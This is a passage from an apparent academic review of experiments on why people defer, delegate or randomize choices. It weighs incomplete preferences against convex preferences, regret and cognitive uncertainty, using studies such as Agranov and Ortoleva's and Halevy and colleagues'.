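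Hill's model lets a person hold some beliefs more confidently than others. Of the earlier gambles, p pays more if a word is a verb and r pays more if it is not. Suppose the gambler's best guess is that the chance of a verb is 1/3. For a choice worth a few dollars, she might be content to assume the chance is between 30 and 35 percent. Gamble r is worth more throughout that range, so she takes it.

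If every payoff were a thousand times larger, she might want to be more confident before choosing. She might be that confident only that the chance is between 25 and 50 percent, and she cannot rank the gambles over that wider range. In Hill's model, she then pays to defer if the fee would bother her less than deciding without enough confidence. Otherwise she acts on her best guess and takes r. An unsure person can therefore look decisive when the stakes are small or the fee is high.

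Seven experiments in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* support part of this account. People deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. Importance made no difference when one option was clearly dominant. Hill's model predicts this, because someone who is certain which option is better does not need more confidence.

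But the effect of importance did not depend on whether the options were in conflict, which is harder to reconcile with the model. If people deferred important decisions only because they lacked confidence, importance should matter more when the options are hard to rank. The paper instead suggests that people treat importance itself as a cue to defer. Someone may pay for more time out of habit, believing that a serious decision deserves it, even when she already knows what she wants.

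### Leaving the choice to chance

Unlike waiting, which may bring new information or a change of taste, a coin toss brings neither. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), in *Flipping a coin*, found signs that some university applicants in Germany choose as if by tossing a coin. Applicants to the country's central clearinghouse submit several ranked lists of universities, although only one list will matter. Someone who prefers Munich to Berlin has no obvious reason to put Munich first on one list and Berlin first on another. If she does, she has in effect entered a lottery between the two. The pattern is common enough to substantially affect which applicants go where.

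Real applicants might vary their lists for tactical reasons or because they misunderstand the procedure, so the researchers also ran experiments. Kübler, Dwenger and Weizsacker report in *Preference for Randomization*, an early summary of the project, that between 15 and 40 percent of participants submitted different rankings of the same prizes when each list had some chance of counting. Submitting conflicting lists makes a participant who strictly prefers one prize less likely to get it. But someone who is indifferent between the prizes loses nothing, so conflicting lists alone do not show that a person cannot rank them.

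Dwenger and colleagues have offered more than one explanation. The early summary mentions indecision, fear of regret and a wish to express uncertainty about how good the prizes are. The 2014 version of the study instead proposes responsibility aversion. A participant may know which prize she prefers but still want chance to decide, so that she is not responsible for the result. She could then have a complete preference over the prizes and also value the randomness itself, which a ranking of the prizes leaves out.

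*Indifference or indecisiveness: a strict discrimination* (Qiu and Ong, 2017) addressed the problem of indifference by charging people to randomize. The 100 subjects played an ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide €20 and a receiver accepts or rejects the division. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. Qiu and Ong focused on receivers facing unequal offers of €0 to €9.

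Each receiver first said whether she would accept or reject each offer. She could then replace her answer with a probability of accepting, in steps of 10 percentage points. Finally, for one randomly drawn offer, she said how much she would pay, up to €2, to use this probability instead of her original answer, which she could use for free.

More than 90 percent of subjects chose to randomize at least once, and those who did randomized on 53 percent of the allocations on average. Decisions to randomize took longer than decisions to accept or reject for certain. Subjects were also willing to pay to randomize, and paid more when their chosen probability was close to 50 percent than when close to 0 or 100. An indifferent person would have no reason to pay or to take longer to decide.

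An incomplete preference can explain the payments if the receiver completes it cautiously, judging each action by its lowest value across her candidate rankings. Suppose she is offered €4 and has two such rankings. In one, only money matters, so accepting is worth €4 and rejecting is worth nothing. In the other, fairness matters so much that rejecting is worth €4 and accepting is worth nothing. She therefore values both actions at €0. A fair coin toss between them is worth €2 under either ranking, so she would pay up to €2 for it.

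Under expected utility theory, a person with a single utility function would not pay to have a coin toss choose between two options, because the value of the toss lies between the values of the options. Qiu and Ong show that the same is true under prospect theory and several other standard models. Paying for the toss therefore rules out indifference and many kinds of complete preference.

Receivers may still randomize for reasons other than indecision. A receiver may believe that a greedy proposer deserves a 40 percent risk of losing everything, but not a certainty of it. She would then accept with a probability of 60 percent because she has a definite view about punishment, not because she cannot decide. Convex preferences can also make randomizing attractive. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) attribute deliberate randomization to a mixture of indifference,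 hedging and incomplete preferences.

A later experiment, reported in *Measuring subjective decision confidence* (Arts, Ong and Qiu, 2021), avoids the issue of punishment. Its 205 subjects chose between lotteries, such as an equal chance of €9 or €1, and 13 different sure payments. They also said how confident they were, and later chose the probability of receiving the lottery instead of the payment. Each subject was paid for one randomly selected decision, so choosing a probability had real consequences, although it carried no fee.

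The chosen probabilities closely followed the subjects' stated confidence, with a median correlation of 0.85. Subjects also randomized over a range of payments close to the range where they said they were not fully sure. Under standard models, a subject would randomize for at most one of the 13 payments in most treatments, because any higher payment would break the tie. Randomizing over a range therefore passes the small-improvement test, just as waiting over a range does. The results suggest that people who randomize often know they are unsure, but they don't show whether these people have no ranking or are uncertain about one they have.

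### Asking someone else to choose

Unlike a coin, another person can offer expertise and take some of the blame. Steffel and Williams's *Delegating Decisions* reports eight experiments in which people were more likely to delegate difficult choices, whether or not the decision was important or the other person was an expert. If people only wanted better advice, the other person's expertise should have mattered.

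Steffel and Williams distinguish disappointment from regret. A person is disappointed when an outcome is worse than she hoped, whoever chose it, and feels regret when she also feels responsible for it. A diner who asks a stranger to choose her meal may feel less responsible if it is bad, though a bad meal is no less likely. Both feelings contributed to delegation in the experiments, but only anticipated regret led to it directly.

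A pilot study with 196 participants tested whether people expect delegation to reduce their responsibility. Participants ranked 14 ice cream flavours, then imagined that a shop had only their fourth and fifth choices and that they disliked the one they got. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.9 if they had chosen the flavour themselves and 4.5 if they had let the server choose. Their ratings of the server's responsibility rose from 1.7 to 3.3. Participants therefore expected to shift some of the responsibility to the server but keep most of it.

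The example also shows why people can find a choice difficult even when they have a preference. These participants had just ranked one flavour fourth and the other fifth. Some may have ranked the two arbitrarily because the task required it, but others may have had a slight preference and still worried about making a mistake. Both groups could be relieved to let Jenny decide.

One way to separate these motives is to change who is responsible while keeping the options the same. Steffel, Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham did this in experiments on choosing for other people. According to the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), participants were less likely to delegate if they would still be officially responsible for the outcome. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status, because they expected to remain responsible. When all the options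 were unappealing, they would delegate to anyone who could take the blame, even someone with no relevant expertise. A missing preference cannot explain these differences, since changing who takes the blame does not make the options easier to rank.

According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves. Fear of blame explains this better than uncertainty about the other person's tastes, since not knowing what a colleague likes for dinner does not explain why someone would hand the decision to a person who knows no more.

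Still, indecision can make people more reluctant to take responsibility for a choice. If the job-seeker were certain that the museum job was better, she would have less reason to fear regretting it. When she cannot rank the two jobs, she cannot justify to herself turning one down, so she may want her sister to choose. Steffel and Williams found that people were less likely to turn down every option in a difficult choice when they could delegate it. Those who would otherwise have turned down every option presumably wanted one of them but did not want to pick it themselves.

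It is less clear that avoiding a decision prevents regret. Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig's *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* combined 59 estimates from 13 papers on deferring, delegating and otherwise avoiding decisions. People who avoided deciding felt slightly less regret on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may still pay to avoid deciding if they expect this to prevent regret.

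### Testing the other explanations

Gerasimou models three reasons for deferral, which lead to different behaviour when the menu changes. Someone who defers because nothing is good enough will take her favourite option if it exceeds a minimum standard. Adding an option can lead her to choose, but never makes her defer if she would have chosen from the smaller menu.

If someone follows the dominant-choice rule, adding an option can make her defer if it is incomparable with her favourite, or make her choose if it is better than everything else. Someone who is overwhelmed defers whenever a menu is too complex. If longer menus are never simpler, adding an excellent option will not get her to choose, but removing some of the others may. An observer who can add and remove options can therefore tell the three reasons for deferring apart, provided the person has only one of them.

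People often have several reasons to defer a choice. *Decide To Defer* (2023) reports that people deferred more often when the options were poor overall, when the options were similar, and earlier in the experiment. The average value of the options was the strongest predictor, so many deferrals may have little to do with incomparability.

Having too many options seems to be a less general explanation for avoiding a choice. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 63 experimental conditions, with 5,036 participants in total, and found that larger menus had almost no effect on average, although the effect varied considerably between studies. Large menus may discourage people from choosing in some situations, but they cannot explain why people avoid choosing between two options.

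The next table shows which explanations remain possible in three of the experiments. For Dhar's study, it covers only the rise in deferral after he added a second attractive option, and it assumes the rise was real.

| Reason for avoiding the choice | Dhar's second study | Danan and Ziegelmeyer | Qiu and Ong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option is good enough | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Too many options | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
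| Hope of learning about the options | Mostly ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Expected change of taste | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Indifference | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Regret or blame | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |

Regret is an unlikely explanation for Danan and Ziegelmeyer's results because a subject who postpones an unpleasant decision still has to make it herself in the second session, and so remains responsible for it. In Qiu and Ong's experiment, by contrast, a receiver who lets chance decide can tell herself that she neither accepted an insulting offer nor threw money away.

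The two experiments that charged a fee therefore leave different explanations open. A person might pay to wait because she expects her tastes to change, but that would not explain paying for a coin toss. She might pay for the coin toss because she fears responsibility, but that gives her little reason to wait if she must choose later anyway. A stronger test would offer the same person both the delay and the coin toss for the same pair of options. If she paid for each, and kept paying after a small improvement to one option, neither motive alone would easily explain her behaviour.

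## When people choose to randomize, is it because they cannot rank the options?

Someone who chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday may have forgotten her first choice. But many people vary their answers even when they know in advance that they will be asked the same question three times in a row, so forgetting cannot be the reason. Many also choose a lottery between two options when an experimenter offers one. They may be unable to rank the options, or they may have complete preferences that are convex, in which case they may prefer the mixture to either option. The difference matters to anyone who wants to give people what they prefer, because people who cannot rank the options may only be using chance to get the decision over with.

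### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In the easy pairs one lottery was plainly better, and in some pairs one lottery dominated the other. In the four hard pairs neither was plainly better. In one hard pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 tokens on two faces and 94 on the other two. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

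The students first answered each question several times, with the repetitions far apart and unannounced. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing the questions would repeat. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so a student could not collect a mix of prizes by varying her answers. Varying them could only turn her prize for that question into a lottery between the two options.

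Ninety percent of students gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent still did when they came in a row. Almost all of these changes were on the hard pairs. With repetitions in a row, between 33 and 48 percent of students varied their answers on each hard pair, while only 6 percent ever did on an easy pair and nobody did when one lottery dominated the other.

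Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation is deliberate. Their argument assumes that a student's tastes and information stay the same across repetitions, and the response times support this. Students took a median of seven seconds over a hard pair of lotteries the first time and two seconds for each repeat, about as long as they took when one option dominated, so they were probably not weighing the lotteries again. Still, Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they cannot rule out from their data that tastes fluctuate even between consecutive questions.

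They also asked the students why they had varied their answers. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had given different answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 said they had done so on purpose, six said they had changed their minds, and only one reported being indifferent. About 70 percent of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. But one student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", which could describe either hedging or an inability to rank the lotteries.

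In one of the widely spaced repetitions, students could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29 percent did so at least once. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of 61 rounds counted, so the expected cost of the coin was less than a tenth of a cent. A few students even bought the coin when one lottery dominated the other and a toss could only hurt them.

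People also do this with larger gambles and with other kinds of choices. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 other students one hard question three times in a row with stakes ten times as high, and half of them varied their answers. So did 34 percent of students choosing between payments on different dates, and 42 percent of those choosing how to divide money among themselves and two strangers.

### Mixing over a range

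In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva measured how much one option can improve before people stop mixing. They gave students a list of 19 rows, each offering a choice between an equal chance of $20 or nothing and a sure sum, which rose from $0 to $20 down the list. On each row, students chose a whole number from 0 to 10, which set their chances of getting each option. Expected utility theory allows a student to mix on at most one row.

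Of the 148 students in the analysis, 72 percent mixed on more than one row. On average, they mixed from $5.30 to $11.90. Many mixtures were close to even, and 53 percent of students gave each option at least a 40 percent chance on more than one row. These near-even mixtures ran from $8.30 to $10.90 on average.

Most of the students who mixed over a range of sums did so even at some sums above $10, the lottery's average payoff, where a risk-averse person would take the sure sum. Yet when the same students had to pick one option on each row of an ordinary list, their choices were usually risk-averse. They tended to switch at a sum near the middle of the wider range and near the cautious end of the narrower one. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people may consider both cautious and bold valuations, mix when they are unsure which to use, and fall back on a cautious one when they have to choose.

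### Why a convex preference predicts the same mixing

Mixing over a range rules out indifference but not a complete preference. The gambler in the earlier example puts the chance of a verb, π, between 1/4 and 1/2 and cannot rank p, worth 9 + 2π dollars to her, against r, worth 14 − 12π. If she must take one and completes her preference cautiously, by comparing worst cases, she takes p, which is worth at least $9.50.

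If she may mix, she can do better. A lottery that gives her p six times in seven and r one time in seven is worth

(6/7)(9 + 2π) + (1/7)(14 − 12π) = 68/7, or about $9.71.

The mixture's value does not depend on π, because what p gains from a higher chance of a verb exactly offsets what r loses. Its worst case is therefore better than that of either gamble, and she would pay up to 21 cents for the mixture.

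An observer who didn't know that her preference was incomplete could describe her differently. Comparing gambles by their worst cases gives each one a number, so the resulting ranking is complete, and it is also convex. Under this description, she can rank the options and prefers to hedge.

The small-improvement test does not distinguish between the two descriptions. If both payoffs of p rise by $1, she still mixes in the same proportions. She stops mixing only when p has improved by $1.50 or r by $2, the same improvements at which the unanimity rule begins to rank the two gambles. The descriptions differ in how she ranks the mixture. Under the cautious ranking she prefers it to both gambles, but under the unanimity rule she cannot rank it against either one. For example, p is worth more than the mixture if π is 1/2 and less if π is 1/4.

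The same difficulty arises when the odds are known and her tastes are imprecise. As Agranov and Ortoleva point out, economists have derived the cautious model both from complete preferences that depart from expected utility and by completing incomplete ones. We therefore cannot tell from choices that fit the model whether her underlying preferences were complete or incomplete.

But the cautious model does not explain all the mixing in their study. Under that model, a mixture of a lottery and a sure sum is never better than both. The utility function that gives the lottery its lowest value also puts the mixture between the lottery and the sure sum, so mixing cannot raise the worst case above the better of the two. Yet nearly three quarters of the students mixed a lottery with sure sums. Explaining this with a complete preference requires a different, more strongly convex one, especially since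 people usually dislike lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.

The evidence on the Allais paradox, in which people break the rules of expected utility by giving extra weight to certainty, is also conflicting. The cautious model predicts that people who show this pattern will mix more. They mixed slightly more in the experiment with repeated questions, but in the experiment with ranges, people with a stronger bias towards certainty tended to mix less, though the relationship was weak.

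### A known urn and an unknown urn

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for randomization that standard models with complete preferences could not explain. An earlier version, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), describes the main task. Each subject picked red or black and could win €15 by drawing a ball of that colour from one of two urns. The first urn held 100 balls in known proportions, which changed by five balls from row to row over 21 rows. A colleague with no other part in the experiment had chosen the colours of the 100 balls in the second urn and sealed it. On each row the subject could take either urn or a middle option labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

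Suppose a subject thinks that her chance of winning with the unknown urn is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, and she judges each option by its worst case. She then treats the unknown urn as a 40 percent chance. If the known urn offers 45 percent, an even mixture of the two has a worst case of 42.5 percent, so she prefers the known urn. If the known urn offers 35 percent, the mixture has a worst case of 37.5 percent, so she prefers the unknown urn. Mixing helped the gambler because r did well when p did badly, but it doesn't help here because the known urn offers the same chance whatever the unknown urn contains. This subject should take the middle option at most once, when the two urns tie at 40 percent.

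Under the unanimity rule, however, she cannot rank the urns when the known one offers 45, 50 or 55 percent, so she might choose the middle option on all three rows.

About half of Cettolin and Riedl's subjects repeatedly chose to randomize. Hardly anyone did so in a second experiment, where the alternative to the known urn was a sure payment, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the published version, Cettolin and Riedl conclude that about half of subjects behave in line with a generalization of Bewley's model. They also rule out mistakes, over- or underweighting of probabilities, and a form of intransitive indifference as explanations.

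A sufficiently general convex preference could still produce this pattern, so Cettolin and Riedl also measured how much subjects would pay to mix. Halevy and colleagues explain that the test relies on the assumption that a person with a complete preference who mixes on many rows must be willing to pay something to do so. She cannot be indifferent on all those rows, because the known urn gets steadily better or worse from row to row, so she must strictly prefer the mixture on some of them. If she will pay nothing to mix, her preference must be incomplete. Adeney (2026) reports in *Motivating Mixtures* that about 16 percent of Cettolin and Riedl's participants behaved consistently with both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomization.

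In the ultimatum-game experiment, people paid to mix, which ruled out indifference but not convexity, a preference for the mixture itself. A refusal to pay is meant to exclude convexity. But a test based on refusal misses anyone who completes an incomplete preference cautiously, since she may also value mixing and pay for it. The test can also wrongly classify someone as unable to rank the options when she likes the mixture too little to pay even a small fee.

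### Which shape is larger?

Halevy and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on a fee. Their 218 students saw two shapes in each of 12 rounds and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. Everyone presumably prefers winning to losing, so any difficulty in ranking the bets came from imprecise beliefs rather than imprecise tastes.

In each round, a student answered three questions. In two of them, she compared a bet, first on the left shape and then on the right, with lotteries that offered the same prize with a known probability. She could answer with a single number or an interval. If the experimenters drew a lottery, she got the lottery if its probability was above her interval, the bet if it was below, and one or the other with equal probability if it was inside. In the third question, she chose between the two bets and could split the probability between them however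 she liked.

A student with one precise probability has no reason to give an interval. If she thinks the left shape has a 70 percent chance of being larger, she answers 70 for left and 30 for right, and bets on left. She mixes the two bets only if she answers 50 to both questions. A student with a convex preference may give intervals, but only certain ones.

Suppose a student answers "45 to 55" for both shapes. Halevy and colleagues show that this is incompatible with any complete and convex preference, given that she prefers a higher chance of the prize. The reasoning goes as follows:

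1. She accepts an even mixture of the left bet and a 55 percent lottery when she could have had the lottery alone. If her preference is complete, the mixture must be at least as good for her as the lottery.
2. By the same reasoning, an even mixture of the right bet and a 55 percent lottery is at least as good as the lottery.
3. If her preference is convex, combining these two mixtures equally gives her something that is also at least as good as the lottery.
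4. Half of this combination is the 55 percent lottery, and the other half is an even split between left and right. The even split wins exactly half the time, whichever shape is larger, so her overall chance of winning is 52.5 percent.
5. She must therefore like a 52.5 percent chance of the prize at least as much as a 55 percent chance, which contradicts the assumption that she prefers the higher chance.

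More generally, if u(L) and u(R) are the upper ends of her two intervals, a complete and convex preference requires that

½ × [(u(L) + u(R))/2 + ½] ≥ the smaller of u(L) and u(R).

A student with incomplete preferences avoids the contradiction at the first step. She mixes because she cannot rank the bet against the lottery, so her choice does not imply that she considers the mixture at least as good as the lottery.

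A second restriction connects the intervals to the choice between the two bets. If she gives the left bet three quarters of the probability or less, the lower end of her interval for left cannot be above 50. If she bets everything on left, the lower end cannot be below 50.

Students mixed the two bets in 63 percent of rounds. In 32 percent of these rounds, their answers fitted indifference, and in another 38 percent they fitted a convex preference but not indifference. The remaining 30 percent fitted neither, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences. This share fell to 26 percent when they left out three very easy rounds and the students who had answered any of those wrongly. They treat these figures as lower bounds, because a person with an incomplete preference may happen to give answers that fit a convex one.

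The figure may also be too high. Among all rounds with at least one interval, 43 percent violate at least one of the two restrictions, but only 18 percent violate the one derived above. The other 25 percent violate only the second. Students mixed the bets in most rounds with intervals, so a typical violation of only the second restriction is to mix the bets after giving an interval for one shape that lies entirely above 50 percent. By the unanimity rule, a student whose probabilities for left are all above 50 percent should bet on left. These answers are as strange for someone with Bewley's kind of incomplete preference as for someone with a convex one, and error may explain some of them, though Halevy and colleagues report checks that they think rule out confusion and random slips as the source of their overall results.

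Other features of the answers fit Bewley's model better. If a student puts the chance that left is larger between 40 and 70 percent, the chance for right must be between 30 and 60, so the four ends of her intervals average 50. The average was between 49 and 51 in about half of the rounds with intervals. In common models that combine several probabilities with a complete preference, the two upper ends must add up to at most 100, but the students' upper ends added up to 126 on average. Averages near 50 are not conclusive, because a student who had no idea how to answer might also place her sliders symmetrically around the middle.

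The comparison of squares with rectangles is more informative. Each student saw one pair of squares and one pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas. She can compare two squares by looking at one side of each, but to compare two rectangles she has to weigh length against width.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Answered exactly 50 for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
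| Gave at least one interval | 32% | 54% |
| Answers incompatible with a complete, convex preference | 19% | 28% |
| Median response time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

The students were about equally good at finding the larger shape in both pairs, so a model that measures difficulty only by the error rate would treat the two tasks alike. But they tended to report an exact tie for squares and a range for rectangles. The difficulty with rectangles resembles the job-seeker's difficulty in weighing pay against interesting work, except that one rectangle is in fact larger and measuring would show which.

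### Offering people their own mixtures

If someone mixes two options because she prefers the mixture to either one, she should choose the mixture again when she sees it later. Adeney tested this online with 900 people. The analysis excluded 224 of them, mostly because they had failed a comprehension question. In the first part, participants used a slider to mix pairs of lotteries with known odds. In the second, they saw one of the original lotteries next to the mixture they had made, now displayed as an ordinary lottery, and could mix again.

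Three explanations predict different answers. Someone with a convex preference should put all the weight on her own mixture, though Adeney also accepted 90 percent as consistent with this. Someone with a complete but noisy ranking should lean the same way both times. If she gave lottery A 70 percent of the weight against B, she presumably ranks A higher, so she should also favour A over a mixture that contains some of B. Adeney calls this explanation "stochastic choice", although it assumes a complete ranking as well as random choice. Someone who cannot rank the lotteries should skip the question and let the computer pick a mixture at random.

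Participants skipped only 9 percent of questions in the first part of the main version. When they answered, they put all the weight on one lottery about half the time. Adeney then looked at the cases in which they gave weight to more than one lottery and also answered the follow-up. Only 15 percent of these cases fitted a convex preference, fewer than the 18 percent that random answers would produce. About 76 percent fitted a noisy ranking, and 20 percent fitted neither. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because some answers fit both explanations.

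This is good evidence against the idea that most people mix because they like the mixture best. It is not conclusive, because some participants may not have recognized their own mixtures. In another version, Adeney told participants that their mixtures would reappear, and the share that fitted a convex preference rose to 24 percent. Participants also tended to avoid lotteries with many possible prizes, which could have made the mixtures look unattractive.

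The 76 percent fit is weaker evidence for a noisy ranking than it appears, because random answers in the second part would have fitted 68.5 percent of the time, given the mixtures people made in the first. One reason is that an even split in the first part counts as a fit whatever the participant does next. About 40 percent of the fitting cases began with an even split, which one might also expect from someone who cannot rank the lotteries. Adeney's figures imply that about 65 percent of the remaining cases fit a noisy ranking, compared with 55 percent for random answers.

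A person with an incomplete preference can also favour the same option in both parts. Suppose she completes that preference by acting on a randomly drawn utility function, much as the gambler could act on a randomly drawn probability. Any function that favours A over B also favours A over a mixture of the two, so she will choose A equally often in both parts. Adeney would classify her as having a noisy ranking.

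Looking at who skips the question is a poor way to detect such a person, because the slider lets her choose exactly an even chance of each lottery, while skipping gives her a mixture she has not seen. Adeney therefore describes the skipping rate as a likely lower bound on uncertainty about preferences. People who skipped a question in the first part answered the related question in the second part 76 percent of the time, so skipping does not seem to reflect a lasting gap in their preferences.

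### What people do between repetitions

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students while recording their computer mouse movements. When repetitions were far apart, 84 percent of students varied their answers, and when they came in a row, 65 percent did. These totals were similar to the original ones. Unlike in the original experiment, almost a quarter of the students varied their answers even when one lottery dominated the other. Students who varied their answers to a hard question when it was repeated at intervals were also not significantly more likely to do so when it was repeated in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva had found such a link and used it to argue that people had the same motive in both cases.

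The mouse always started at the bottom of the screen, with one lottery at the top left and the other at the top right. Psychologists often take a curved path as a sign that the person is drawn to the option she rejects. When students faced the same choice three times in a row, the paths were most curved the first time and much straighter afterwards, as if students had planned all three answers at the start. When the repetitions were far apart, the paths were equally curved each time.

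Twelve students had varied their answers when one lottery dominated, and their paths were more erratic when they switched. They switched often when repetitions were far apart but only about once when repetitions came in a row, which suggests that most of their switches were errors. The other students switched about equally often in both cases. When repetitions were far apart, their paths looked the same whether they switched or not, and Adamo and Coricelli conclude that they switched deliberately.

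The evidence does not establish that conclusion. Someone who cannot rank two lotteries and picks whichever comes to mind would also move the mouse the same way each time, without planning to randomize. The sample is small, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the mouse paths. Adamo and Coricelli also compared two simple models of the choices and found that expected utility with errors fitted better than a model in which people toss a coin when the options are nearly tied, but they consider both models too simple to settle the question.

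In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) ran a similar experiment in Rome with 109 students and a new set of lotteries. When the repetitions were far apart, students departed from their first answer in 34 percent of choices between easy pairs and 38 percent between hard ones. When the repetitions were in a row, these figures fell to 20 and 27 percent. They attribute the difference to lapses of attention and memory, and most of the remaining inconsistency to deliberate randomization.

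They then looked for the features of a pair that made people switch. Whether a pair was easy or hard made little difference, but conflict between the lotteries' attributes mattered. In one pair, for example, the first lottery paid 17.5 on average and the second only 15, but the second offered twice the chance of the top prize of 30. Students switched most often when the attributes conflicted and they had just picked the lottery with the better chance of the top prize. Manghi and colleagues suggest that people usually follow one attribute and occasionally try for the top prize.

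The unanimity rule would also predict switching when attributes conflict. If one candidate ranking gives most weight to the average payoff and another to the top prize, they will order exactly these pairs differently. Manghi and colleagues did not test for incomplete preferences, so their results do not favour either reading. The results also do not rule out ordinary error. They say that closeness in average payoff does not explain switching, but in the two models that include conflict between attributes, students switched more when the average payoffs were closer.

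### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how experimenters offer the mixture. When Cettolin and Riedl's subjects chose between a known urn and a sure payment, hardly any of them mixed more than once. When Agranov and Ortoleva's students chose between a lottery with known odds and a sure payment, 72 percent did. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects could mix only by declaring themselves indifferent, while Agranov and Ortoleva's entered a number between 0 and 10. A scale may invite intermediate answers from people who would otherwise choose one option, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because 37 percent of Agranov and Ortoleva's students chose an exactly even mixture on more than one row. The word "indifferent" may also have put off people who did not feel that the options were equal.

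The studies also differ in what makes the options hard to rank and in what they accept as a sign of incompleteness.

| Study | What is hard to judge | How people can mix | Sign of an incomplete preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Ortoleva, ranges | How much risk to take | Any chance in steps of 10 points | None that excludes convexity |
| Cettolin and Riedl | The contents of an urn | Even chance only | Mixing on several rows, then refusing to pay for it |
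| Halevy and colleagues | Which shape is larger | Intervals, and any mixture of the two bets | Answers that no complete, convex preference allows |
| Adeney | How much risk to take | Slider or ten repeated choices | Skipping the question |

Urns with unknown contents and awkward shapes make beliefs imprecise, while the lotteries in the other two studies have known odds. People might well hedge more in one setting and fluctuate more in the other, but none of these experiments gives the same people both kinds of task under the same rules.

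How the studies classify answers matters at least as much. Halevy and colleagues have no category for a complete ranking with noise, so they count noisy answers as convexity or incompleteness. Adeney has such a category, but it is broad enough to include many people who cannot rank the lotteries. If Adeney had treated every answer that fitted neither convexity nor noise as a sign of incompleteness, the share attributed to incompleteness would have been 20 percent instead of almost zero, though random answers would have produced an even larger share. Halevy and colleagues did not let their students skip questions, so by Adeney's measure none of the students would have had incomplete preferences.

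## Could a settled preference lie beneath the inconsistency?

People also give unstable answers to questions that have a right answer. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head may get 398 on Monday and 418 on Thursday, though the product is always 408. Preferences could work the same way. The job-seeker may have a complete ranking of jobs but find it hard to work out where the museum job ranks. Her answers would then be varying estimates of a settled preference.

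### Doubting one's own best choice

Enke and Graeber (2023) studied this difficulty in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, using online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Cognitive uncertainty is their term for a person's doubt about which decision maximizes her own expected utility. In standard theory, a person knows that a gamble may turn out badly but never doubts that it was the right one to take. Enke and Graeber asked participants what sure sum a lottery was worth to them. If a participant said $8, they then asked how certain she was that she valued the lottery at between $7.50 and $8.50. In more than 80 percent of cases, participants were less than fully certain.

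Other participants knew what two bags of coloured balls contained, saw one or more balls that a computer had drawn from one of the bags, and estimated the chance that it was bag A. The laws of probability determine the answer, just as one of Halevy and colleagues' rectangles really was larger, yet people expressed some doubt more than 90 percent of the time. In both tasks, less certain people gave answers closer to the middle, as if likely and unlikely events were more similar than they are. Enke and Graeber also cite Oprea (2022), who removed the risk from lottery problems and still found the usual distortions. Attitudes to risk cannot explain distortions in choices that involve no risk, so some of what looks like taste must come from difficulty with the calculation.

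In Enke and Graeber's model, a person has a correct answer but can reach only a noisy estimate of it, s. She combines this estimate with a default d, the answer she would give without thinking:

answer = λs + (1 − λ)d.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the precision of a person's thinking. Suppose a risk-neutral woman values a lottery that pays $20 with a chance of 10 percent, which is worth $2 to her. If her default is $10 and λ is 0.7, she will say $4.40 on average. If the chance of winning is 90 percent, she will say $15.60 on average instead of $18. Her answers change from one occasion to the next because s does. People with more cognitive uncertainty did vary their answers more when a question was repeated.

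Enke and Graeber then wrote some of the same probabilities as algebraic expressions. People became less certain, and their answers moved further towards the middle. The lotteries had not changed, so a gap in people's preferences over lotteries cannot explain the shift.

None of this shows that a complete ranking lies behind every unstable choice. Enke and Graeber warn that their question cannot identify the source of the doubt, and they list not knowing one's true preferences as one possibility. The question also presupposes that the participant has a true valuation, but someone without one would presumably report low certainty too.

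A person might also be able to work out which option she prefers but not think it worth the effort. Suppose one lottery is worth 40 cents more to her than another. Working out which is better raises her chance of picking it from 50 to 100 percent, so she gains 20 cents on average. If the experimenter pays for only one decision in 75, the average gain falls to about a quarter of a cent, so guessing is sensible.

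This idea leads back to a familiar formula. Let q be her chance of taking A, and suppose that precision costs more the closer q gets to 0 or 1. She chooses q to maximize

q·u(A) + (1 − q)·u(B) − c[q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)],

where c measures how costly precision is. The best choice is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]/c)),

which is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/c. That model can therefore describe someone with a complete ranking who takes only as much care as the stakes justify. But such a person should respond strongly to higher stakes. If she takes the better lottery 60 percent of the time, and her utility is proportional to money, multiplying all the payoffs by ten should raise that to 98 percent. When Agranov and Ortoleva raised the stakes tenfold, half of their 26 students still varied their answers.

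### What one best estimate predicts

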